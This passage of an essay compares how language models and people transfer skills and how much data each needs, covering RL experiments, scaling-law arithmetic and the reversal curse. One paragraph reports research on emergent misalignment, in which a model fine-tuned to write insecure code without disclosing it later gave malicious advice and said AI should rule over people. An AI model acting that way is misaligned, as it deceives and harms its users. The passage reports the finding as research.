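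In both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, models still solved almost none of the problems that required a new strategy after RL. Training on a task therefore seems to carry over to new combinations of its parts, at least after some practice in combining, but not to new methods. All these models are small, though, and few people invent a new method just by practising an old one either.

### More varied training

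Xi's models gained a little in most of the environments where they had not trained, but Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training usually made their model worse elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated laboratory called SciWorld, and a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban. The model gained 36 points on average in the environment where it trained. Its scores in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons, by about 6 points on average.

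Part of that loss was the loss of a recently learned skill. The original model almost always failed in WebShop, so Liu and colleagues gave one version a short course of RL there before the main experiment, which raised its score to 34.4%. After training in ALFWorld or Sokoban, that score fell to about 15%. Another version first learned from examples of WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. It kept much more of its WebShop skill but lost more in Sokoban, which the examples did not cover.

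Training in an environment with similar subject matter can lower a model's score more than training in a less similar one. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in Sokoban cut it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a training environment preserves other skills better if the model has to read more at each step and plan further ahead. They compared only four environments and call their evidence for this indicative.

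The researchers then made the training environments more demanding by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the attempts. For one version trained in WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% it had before any of this training. In the other 14 comparisons with added details, the model still scored lower than it had at the start, so the details mostly just made the decline smaller.

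Having the model write out its reasoning made a larger difference. One version did slightly better in ALFWorld when trained there without written reasoning than with it, but it scored 0.8% on WebShop instead of 15.2%. A test in ALFWorld alone would have favoured the model that had lost almost all its ability on the shopping task. Liu and colleagues think a model that has to explain its steps is less likely to learn shortcuts that work in only one environment.

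Another way to add variety is to train in more than one environment. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in each pair of environments, one after the other and in both orders. The model lost little of its performance in the first environment. After WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, its WebShop score was 86.3, compared with 86.5 before the second stage. But training in two environments improved performance in other environments only slightly more than training in one. The model gained an average of 3.8 points in the three environments it had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment.

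The order of training sometimes mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an environment with a lot of guidance to one with little works like a course that gets steadily harder.

Two environments are too few to properly test Amodei's hope that RL will begin to generalise once it covers enough tasks, as pretraining did. Xi and colleagues also trained the model on all five environments mixed together, which worked about as well as training on them in sequence but left no untrained environment for testing. A better test would increase the number of training environments from a few to hundreds and measure the gains on the same set of untrained ones each time. Until someone publishes such a test, the low forgetting supports the sceptical reading as well as the hopeful one, because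 developers can keep adding skills without relying on any of them to transfer to other tasks.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour across many unrelated topics. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should rule over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

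A comparison model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. That model did not go on to behave badly in other conversations. The first model probably did so because its examples made it act like an assistant that harms its users, and it kept acting that way when the subject changed, rather than because of anything about the code itself.

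Insecure code contains no opinions about who should rule whom, so the model must have learned those from its pretraining data, which includes many fictional villains. It could have written a villain's speech before the fine-tuning if asked. Emergent misalignment is therefore the spread of a tendency to use an ability the model already had. It shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that new skills extend far beyond the task they were learned on.

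Reasoning training is a harder case because its benefits look like a skill. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models on larger models' solutions to puzzles with no real-world content. Some puzzles involved finding the next number in a sequence, and others involved working out which variables must be true for a logical formula to hold. The models then improved by up to 14.60 points on tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

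This is wider transfer than anything in the experiments with WebShop and related tasks. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning skills, particularly deduction, because models trained on deduction did best. But the differences were small. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, had a best average score on the realistic tasks of 70.14 after training on deduction puzzles, 69.49 after number sequences and 69.34 after puzzles about working backwards from a conclusion. If the particular skill were responsible, we would expect the type of puzzle to matter more.

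When Qwen3-8B learned from solutions by a version of Llama, it became worse at the abstract puzzles in 43 of 48 comparisons. Yet it also got its best average on the realistic tasks after training on Llama's solutions. This also suggests that something more general than skill at the puzzles may have helped it on the realistic tasks, such as a habit of working through a problem in order before answering.

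One way to tell a skill from a disposition is to prompt the untrained model for the behaviour. If an instruction such as "search only for the important details" raises the shopping score as much as training in SearchQA did, then the training taught the model when to do something it could already do. If no instruction helps, the training probably taught it something new. Neither Xi's experiment nor Cao's includes this comparison.

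A disposition can still be valuable, and people may often transfer dispositions too. In the radiation problem, most people who had memorised the general's story could use it once they got a hint, so what they lacked was the tendency to look for it. A model that learned to check its work while training on programming, and then did the same in medicine, would be more useful in medicine without having gained any medical knowledge.

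### The ratio for people

In Sala and Gobet's analysis, people who practised working memory exercises gained about a ninth as much on distant abilities as on other memory tasks. Xi's 7B model gained about a twelfth as much in other environments as in the one where it trained. The two fractions measure different things, and correcting them would move them in different directions, so their similarity doesn't show that premise 2 describes both LLMs and people.

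The human figure leaves out the gain on the exercises themselves, so it is not a true transfer ratio. People usually improve most at the exact task they practise, so their true ratio is probably lower than a ninth. S.F.'s ratio would be lower still, since his digit span rose more than tenfold.

The units also differ. Sala and Gobet measured gains in standard deviations, whereas Xi and colleagues measured them in points out of 100. A model that starts at 67, as this one did in BabyAI, can therefore gain at most 33 points. A different starting level could change the ratio even if the model learned the same things.

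Sala and Gobet's figure also comes from comparisons with active control groups, whereas Xi and colleagues compared each trained model with one that had no further training. In BabyAI, all four kinds of training on other tasks raised the score by 5.9 to 13.3 points. Much of that gain probably comes from general practice at working step by step in a text environment, and a comparison with an active control would remove most of it.

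However, the models had to handle new commands without practice, while people in transfer studies usually take tests in a familiar form. The distance between the training and test tasks also differs. Shopping online and answering questions with a search engine have more in common than remembering digits and reading, but nobody has measured both pairs on a common scale.

Both figures measure only how well the learner does straight away, and people's advantage may lie in learning the next task faster. Xi and colleagues' paired training partly tests this. In 5 of 20 cases, the model finished with a higher score in its second environment than a model trained only there, but on average it finished 2.3 points lower. Earlier training did not generally raise the model's final score, though it could still have helped the model learn faster, which final scores do not measure.

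## Sample efficiency and what the data counts show

Sample efficiency means how few examples, or how little practice, a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Premise 3 is that LLMs need far more examples than people, even after accounting for what each brings to the task. The usual estimates of this gap are enormous, but it can shrink a thousandfold, or even reverse, depending on what people count.

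### What a comparison has to fix

Suppose a Spanish speaker can hold a simple conversation in Portuguese after 50 hours of lessons, and someone who speaks only Korean needs 300. The hours are poor evidence of which of them learns better, because the Spanish speaker started with a better prior. A prior is everything a learner brings to a task before seeing any of the task's data, whether inherited, built in or learned earlier.

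The comparison also needs a target level, because the neighbour might have caught up by the time both can translate a contract. It needs a unit of data too, because someone who plays a one-hour recording ten times has had ten hours of practice but only one hour of new material.

Comparisons with LLMs often leave the unit of data, the target or the learner's priors unspecified. Wilkins quotes the cognitive scientist Michael Frank as saying that toddlers begin to produce sentences after taking in about 10 to 30 million words, whereas training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator". This comparison measures data in words and takes sensible sentences as the target, but the priors differ because GPT-2, unlike a newborn's brain, starts from random weights.

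### Patel's count

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. With sixteen waking hours a day until the age of 18, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Rounding the human figure to 200 million and treating a token as a word, which is close enough here, gives

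10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

His "close to a million fold" is therefore near the top of the range. The human figure could also be too high. Recordings of young children suggest they hear a few million words a year from adults, which would come to only tens of millions by age 12.

The ratio compares learners who reach different levels of skill, however. A leading model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old can do. A model would presumably need far fewer tokens to match only an 18-year-old's command of English, but nobody has established how many. The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, is an attempt to find out. Its larger word limit is 100 million, roughly the number a child is estimated to have encountered by age 13. Contestants gained little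 by arranging the text from easy to hard, so a better ordering of material is probably not the main reason children need so few words.

### Sight, sound and touch

Children also see, hear and handle the things the words refer to. Patel estimates that including sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but the model would still have roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much data.

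Counting in bits reverses the result. Measurements of retinal cells in guinea pigs suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so the two together might supply 12 million bits of distinct information. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12:

12 million × 200 million = 2.4 quadrillion bits

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 160 trillion bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

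| Unit | Person | Model | Who has more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to age 18 | 200 million | 10–100 trillion | Model, by 50,000 to 500,000 times |
| Tokens including the senses, to adulthood | 10–100 billion | 10–100 trillion | Model, by 100 to 10,000 times |
| Bits, from the eyes alone, to age 12 | 2.4 quadrillion | 160 trillion | Person, by 15 times |

Patel and Steven Byrnes both reply that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain. If a child can go without almost all of that data and be no less intelligent, the number of bits is a poor measure of what the child learns from. Much of what the eye sends is repetition, since a kitchen, for example, looks nearly the same from one second to the next.

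This reply works against the argument from the count in bits, but it does not show that the senses contribute nothing. A blind child still learns what a cup is by holding one, and a deafblind child learns a great deal by touch. Patel cites no study on this point. He also argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is doubtful, because a deaf child in a signing family sees language all day.

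Byrnes adds that anyone who counts the child's sensory input should also count the images and video in the models' training data, which would reduce the child's advantage.

### What a genome can hold

Numbers support Patel's point to Karpathy that the genome has too little room for much knowledge. It has about three billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

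The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, though Patel gives a higher figure of 3 gigabytes. Only part of it has anything to do with the brain. Patel estimates that the leading models have 5 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, such a model would take up 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much as 750 megabytes.

A useful prior can be small, though. The rule "pay attention to anything new" is short but could direct years of learning. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which determine what the brain treats as an error. He credits Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions were the more important discovery.

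Experiments with machines suggest that compact priors can help. The game-playing program Agent57 receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common test set, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player can wander for a long time without scoring. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on patterns from simple grid programs before showing it any text. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text. The patterns contained no facts about the world, so the model must have learned something more general from them, such as how to work out a hidden rule from a sequence.

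Byrnes doubts that inborn rewards explain much of the human advantage. He expects most of it to come from a way of learning that AI researchers have not yet found, in which the brain builds a model of the world and plans with it. Either account would explain why people need less data without showing that the comparison is unfair.

### Games without familiar cues

Some of what looks like fast learning comes from using what was learned earlier. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. Players got no instructions. The researchers then redrew the game to hide familiar cues but kept its layout, rules and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

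| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn as misleading things, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
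| All the object cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The true average completion time is probably above 20 minutes, since the people who quit would presumably have taken longer than those who stayed.

Hiding the location of objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. The cues that mattered most also correspond to what infants learn earliest. Babies of two months already expect objects to hold together and move as wholes, but take much longer to learn to recognise particular objects.

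The game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one to compare people with a machine. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses with the familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. An RL program with random starting weights and a reward for curiosity took about 4 million either way. Removing the familiar pictures therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

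The remaining 600-fold advantage does not isolate how well people learn, because the players still knew how arrow keys work, that things fall down, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. No person or program played a version in which nothing people already know would help, and such a version is hard to imagine.

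The RL program also had a small prior. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar objects no longer looked alike, probably because it used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. That design takes only a few lines of code, which is another reason to think a genome could hold useful priors.

Programmers can also build much richer priors into a program. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes a program that starts with human-like ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals, and learns Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. This supports the view that priors account for much of the human advantage in games. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because people wrote those ideas into the program rather than having a neural network learn them.

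Priors can also hurt performance. In another game from the same study by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much.

### The cost of one more skill

Patel's strongest argument is that even a pretrained model needs examples from many experts to learn each new skill. It is his strongest because it holds whether pretraining is compared to childhood or to evolution. As evidence, he points to the data companies Mercor and Surge, which advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews, and consultants to produce exemplary market research.

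However, companies may buy more data than a model needs. A developer may hire a hundred lawyers to improve a model that usually gets a contract right into one that almost always does, whereas a law firm would accept a trainee who still makes mistakes. Patel also infers that data is important from Epoch AI's finding that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can copy data through a model's public service but cannot copy its design that way. The short delay is only weak evidence, because designs can also spread when researchers publish methods and change employers.

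A controlled experiment gives a better measure. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave a pretrained version of Llama with 3 billion weights further training on mathematical text. They then tested it on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Training after the original pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.25% |
| 4 billion tokens, ordinary method | 30.59% |
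| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.82% |
| The same, averaging the predictions of eight models | 40.58% |
| 73 billion tokens, ordinary method | 39.23% |

The researchers estimate that better training reduced the data needed about 17.5-fold, but 4 billion tokens is still far more than a student sees. Reading that much at Patel's 2,000 words an hour would take about 340 years of sixteen-hour days, and models trained on it got fewer than half the problems right. A larger model would probably have needed less data, but the result still supports Patel's claim that the gap does not disappear once a model has a prior.

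### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, while Patel estimates that the leading models have about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, a model as big as a brain might learn from as little data as a person does.

Patel rejects this with a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this equation to the results:

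loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from the runs.

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade weights for data. The best choice is the point at which a 1% increase in one and a 1% decrease in the other leave the loss unchanged:

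α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting this into the first equation gives the loss of a compute-optimal model:

loss − E = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now let the model have unlimited weights, so that A/N^α falls to zero. To reach the same loss, it needs a smaller number of tokens, D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

The saving in data is therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a saving of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.1.

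The same method gives the saving for models that are larger but not infinite:

| Size compared with a compute-optimal model | Saving, original exponents | Saving, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 times (100 trillion weights instead of 5 trillion) | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 | 7.1 |

A model with one weight for every synapse in the brain would need only about a quarter as much data. Dividing the lowest estimate of the gap, 50,000, by the largest saving in the table still leaves a gap of almost 6,000. Patel's claim about a different scaling curve rests on a calculation like this.

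### How far the formula can be trusted

The equation treats size and data as separate terms in a sum, which may be wrong. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured how the loss changed across hundreds of training runs and found that the two interact, so that extra data helps a large model more than a small one. They fitted a new equation that raises the sum of the two terms to a power:

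loss = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This does not support the idea that size is enough. For any k, two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the formula for the saving stays the same and only the exponents change. The four fits that Videau and colleagues report give savings between about 2.6 and 8.6, which supports Patel's claim that different constants would not alter the nature of the result.

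His derivation also assumes that the model started with the best balance of weights and data. Developers often train small models on much more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. According to Kim and colleagues, some have been trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, compared with an optimum of around 20. With the corrected exponents, giving such a model unlimited weights would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 160. The same may apply to self-driving cars, since the program has to fit on a computer in the car and may need more miles of driving to make up for its small size. The smaller saving fits the largest LLMs better, because Patel's figures imply a ratio of about 2 to 20 tokens per weight for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Even a 160-fold saving would leave a gap of about 300-fold at the low end.

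Extrapolation is a more serious problem. The original runs used models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A brain has about 500,000 synapses for every word a person meets by adulthood, far more than the number of weights per token in any of those runs. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight because the formula fitted them badly. For unclear reasons, the losses in those runs were up to 70% higher than in others that used similar amounts of compute. So the formula is least reliable when there are few tokens per weight, as there would be for a brain.

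In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the blogger and researcher Gwern Branwen proposes training an extremely large network on a small, varied set of data, with very large changes to its weights at each step. He thinks the network might do badly for most of its training and then jump to a solution that generalises as people do. He rates the idea "unlikely", but if he is right, we can infer little from the measured curves about how a brain-sized model would learn.

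Models with similar loss can also differ in skill. Loss is an average over all text, and Reizinger and colleagues proved for a simplified case that two models can have almost the same loss but different abilities. Comparing models with people is even harder, because LLMs have been better than people at predicting the next token since at least 2022, so no amount of reading would bring a person to a model's loss. Patel's 50,000-fold or larger gap is about the words people need to become competent, while the eightfold saving is about the tokens a model needs to reach a given loss. Dividing one by the other assumes that the same saving applies to the tokens needed to reach a given level of skill.

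The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Patel's. The measured trends suggest that larger versions of today's models, trained in the same way, would still need vastly more text than people do. The fitted curves cannot show whether a different way of training would reduce that need.

### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use data sparingly, because new text has usually been cheaper than the computing power needed to extract more from old text. This may change. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

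The simplest way to need less new text is to train on the same text more than once. Up to about four passes can work almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. With more passes, a model starts to memorise its training data and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting.

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model developers could train if computing power were unlimited. They restricted most of their models to 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate for a person's entire upbringing. With ordinary training, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Overfitting was the likely cause, so they used much stronger weight decay, a method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and makes memorising harder. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this change,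 larger models again did better than smaller ones.

They also trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million weights each did better than the loss they predicted for a single model of unlimited size. One possible explanation is that each model picks up a different set of useful clues. Combining all these methods gave the following results:

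| Method | How much less data it needs than ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion weights | 2.09 times (measured) |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited weights | 2.29 times (extrapolated) |
| Five models with 1.4 billion weights each | 3.75 times (measured) |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 times (extrapolated) |

A single model can keep most of the benefit of using several. Kim and colleagues used eight models to write new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original, which kept 83% of the improvement. The gains also carried over from predicting text to answering questions. On three standard tests, their best group of models scored 9% higher on average than their best ordinarily trained model.

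Researchers have since reported larger reductions in data needs. A 2026 method that trains a varied population of models on 100 million tokens, over many passes, cut the data needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 12.9. If a reduction of that size held for the largest models, it would shrink a 50,000-fold gap to about 4,000-fold.

The shape of the learning curves matters more to the dispute than the size of the savings. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each method. All three curves had nearly the same exponent for data, between 0.23 and 0.24, so the proportion of data that the better methods saved stayed roughly constant as the data grew. The estimates are noisy and cover only an eightfold range of data. But if people's learning curves are steeper than those of LLMs, these methods have not begun to reduce that difference.

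### Two hours of Atari

Game-playing programs have made much larger gains. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. It learns a model of how the game responds to its moves, tries out possible moves in that model before choosing one, and later goes back over its old games to learn more from them. Its results are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score:

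score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

The average was 2.43 and the median 1.29. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, although it lacked what humans gain from evolution and childhood.

It scored far above humans in some games and far below them in others, a difference that averages across games can hide. In Asterix, a fast game with frequent rewards, it scored about 62,000 against a human score of 8,500. In Private Eye, where the player has to search for clues over a long period, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. This fits Dubey's results, since knowing what a key is for matters most in a game that gives little feedback.

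Byrnes objects that practice inside a learned model should count too. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself about 40 million times. Byrnes says he would still regard the 40 million games as an important fact about how the program learns, even if a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the other 39,999,900 inside its learned model. A program's simulated games are additional to its two hours, whereas a person who plays chess in her head isn't paying attention to much else, so her imagined games take up some of the same waking hours that Patel has already counted.

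The same objection applies to repeated text. Kim's best group of five models needed less new data because the models trained far more on the data they had. If each model made 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, as the researchers' usual settings suggest, the five together processed 16 billion tokens.

The right count depends on the purpose. A company that can collect only a few hundred examples of a rare disease cares how many real examples its model needs, and repeated or imagined practice reduces that number. Someone who wants to know whether a machine learns as a person does should count all the practice on both sides. A person's practice is hard to count because the brain also replays memories during sleep, and some of its simulation may be unconscious. Nobody has measured how much practice this adds. Another researcher suggested to Byrnes that such simulation might run orders of magnitude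 faster than real experience, but Byrnes said he did not find this plausible.

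## People and LLMs given the same lessons

Premise 4 is that people and LLMs given the same lessons make different errors on new cases. Researchers can't test this with pretraining, because a person can't read trillions of tokens or start from random weights, as a model does. Fine-tuning and in-context learning are easier to compare with human learning, because both happen after the model already knows a good deal. Researchers can invent a few facts, teach them to a group of people, and then either train a model on the same sentences or put those sentences in its prompt. They can then give the people and the model the same test, although the two still start with different priors.

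### Facts that work in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually also name the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often could not reverse a fact in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings. The name always came first for some facts, and the description always came first for others.

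| What came first in training | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model trained on sentences that put a name before its description gave the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Models with 350 million to 175 billion weights all failed. Training on 40,000 examples instead of 3,000 did not help, and neither did adding other facts that appeared in both orders. But a model such as GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

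Training on a sentence about Barrington raises the probability of the description after the name. The reverse question needs the probability of the name after the description, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description)

Suppose 30 names are equally likely, and a model gives the description a probability of 50% after the right name and 0.1% after each of the other 29. If its probabilities were consistent, it would give the right name a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.001), or about 95%, after the description. But an LLM does not calculate one probability from the other, and nothing in its training forces the two to be consistent. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step improves only the prediction the model is making, not the prediction in the opposite direction.

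"The Reversal Curse" did not test people, though it notes that we recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards. The researchers knew of no human effect as stark as a fall to zero accuracy. They also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Many film fans who have heard that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer would also struggle to name her son if given only her name.

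The failure depends partly on how the model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once in reverse with names left intact. This fairly simple change made the models far better at reversals without adding any facts. The researchers argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of ordinary tokens because most facts come up only rarely. Much of the gap would therefore remain if models were trained on more ordinary text.

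### A ranking of five chess players

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, supplied the missing comparison with people. They made up rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess, such as Lincoln first, then Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley and Kennedy. The lessons covered only the four pairs of neighbours in the ranking and always named each pair in the same order. A learner might see "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", answer true or false, and then be told the right answer. The test covered all ten pairs in both orders. Some questions reversed a lesson, such as whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Others required combining lessons, such as to compare Lincoln with Roosevelt.

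The rankings were invented, so general knowledge could not supply the answers, but it could mislead. Half the rankings therefore put Presley above Einstein, which most people would not expect.

Seventy-two people went through the lessons 20 times, with arithmetic questions in between. Han and McClelland kept the 54 who got at least 80% of the lesson questions right in the last four rounds. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama and one model from DeepSeek, each with about 70 billion weights, on the same sentences. In a separate test, they put five rounds of lessons in the models' prompts instead.

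| Learner | Rounds needed to pass 90% on the lessons | Test accuracy, Einstein above Presley | Test accuracy, Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 10 | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | About 35 | 79% | 73% |
| Models with the lessons in the prompt | 2 | Better than fine-tuned models, worse than people | Better than fine-tuned models, worse than people |

These averages make the fine-tuned models look closer to people than they were. Eight of the 40 test questions came straight from the lessons, so a learner who memorised those and guessed the rest would average

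(8 + 0.5 × 32) / 40 = 60%

Assuming that everyone got those eight questions right, the fine-tuned models scored about 73% and 66% on the other, new questions, compared with about 88% and 82% for people. The fine-tuned models were at chance on reversed questions, somewhat better on chained comparisons, and best when comparing the top player with the bottom one. That last comparison does not really require a chain, because the top player wins every comparison in the lessons and the bottom player loses every one.

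After the test, Han and McClelland asked the 54 people how they had worked out their answers. Twenty-nine said they had kept a ranking of all five players in mind during the lessons, and 37 said they had done so during the test. The others mostly remembered the separate comparisons and combined them when a question required it. People with a ranking in mind scored about 10 percentage points higher and answered faster. They took about the same time for every type of question, whereas the others slowed down for most of the reversed and chained ones.

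These are self-reports, and the people who built a ranking may have been better at reasoning. But they were also much more likely to write down the correct order afterwards, and the response times fit their account.

Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 70B the finished ranking in its prompt, and it answered almost perfectly. It also did about as well as people when given only the lessons relevant to each question. So the model could use a ranking, but it did not build one from the lessons, even when prompted to reason in writing first.

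Every fine-tuning run reached 100% on the lessons, a higher score than the people achieved, so forgetting the lessons does not explain the fine-tuned models' failures. Han and McClelland excluded 18 people who had not learned the lessons well. This makes sense for a study of generalisation, but it makes people look more reliable than they were. The comparison of learning speeds is weaker, because it depends on settings such as how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers also used only one fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

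The fine-tuned models may also have been at a disadvantage because they answered without reasoning in writing first. People could take time to go over what they remembered before answering, but Han and McClelland tested written reasoning only with the lessons in the prompt. If a fine-tuned model had first written out "Lincoln is better than Einstein", it could then have reversed the written sentence.

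All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The in-context result is the most likely to be out of date, since a current reasoning model could probably put five names in order easily. The failure after fine-tuning is more likely to have lasted, because it resembles the reversal curse, which did not go away in larger models.

### Reading a fact or training on it

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, directly compared the two ways of teaching a model. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund's sentences about invented celebrities or put all the sentences in its prompt. The model answered reversed questions almost perfectly with the sentences in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence,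 whatever the question.

The gap was smaller with other material. Lampinen and colleagues also invented words for 110 kinds of animals and objects and wrote 2,200 short articles about how they were related. After fine-tuning on these, the model did better than chance on reversed facts. Other facts in the articles could help it reach the answer. For example, "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" both help connect eagles with birds. When the articles stated only which larger category a category belonged to, the model did poorly on further questions about that category, even with the articles in the prompt.

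Fine-tuning can also work much better if the model first draws conclusions from the training text. The researchers had a model write down what followed from the training sentences, then trained on these conclusions along with the original text. This raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions to about the level the model reached with everything in the prompt, and on some other tests accuracy was higher than with the prompt. The original sentences implied all of the conclusions, so the model already had the information but needed it in a more usable form. The main experiments used only one model, and the researchers did not test people on the same questions.

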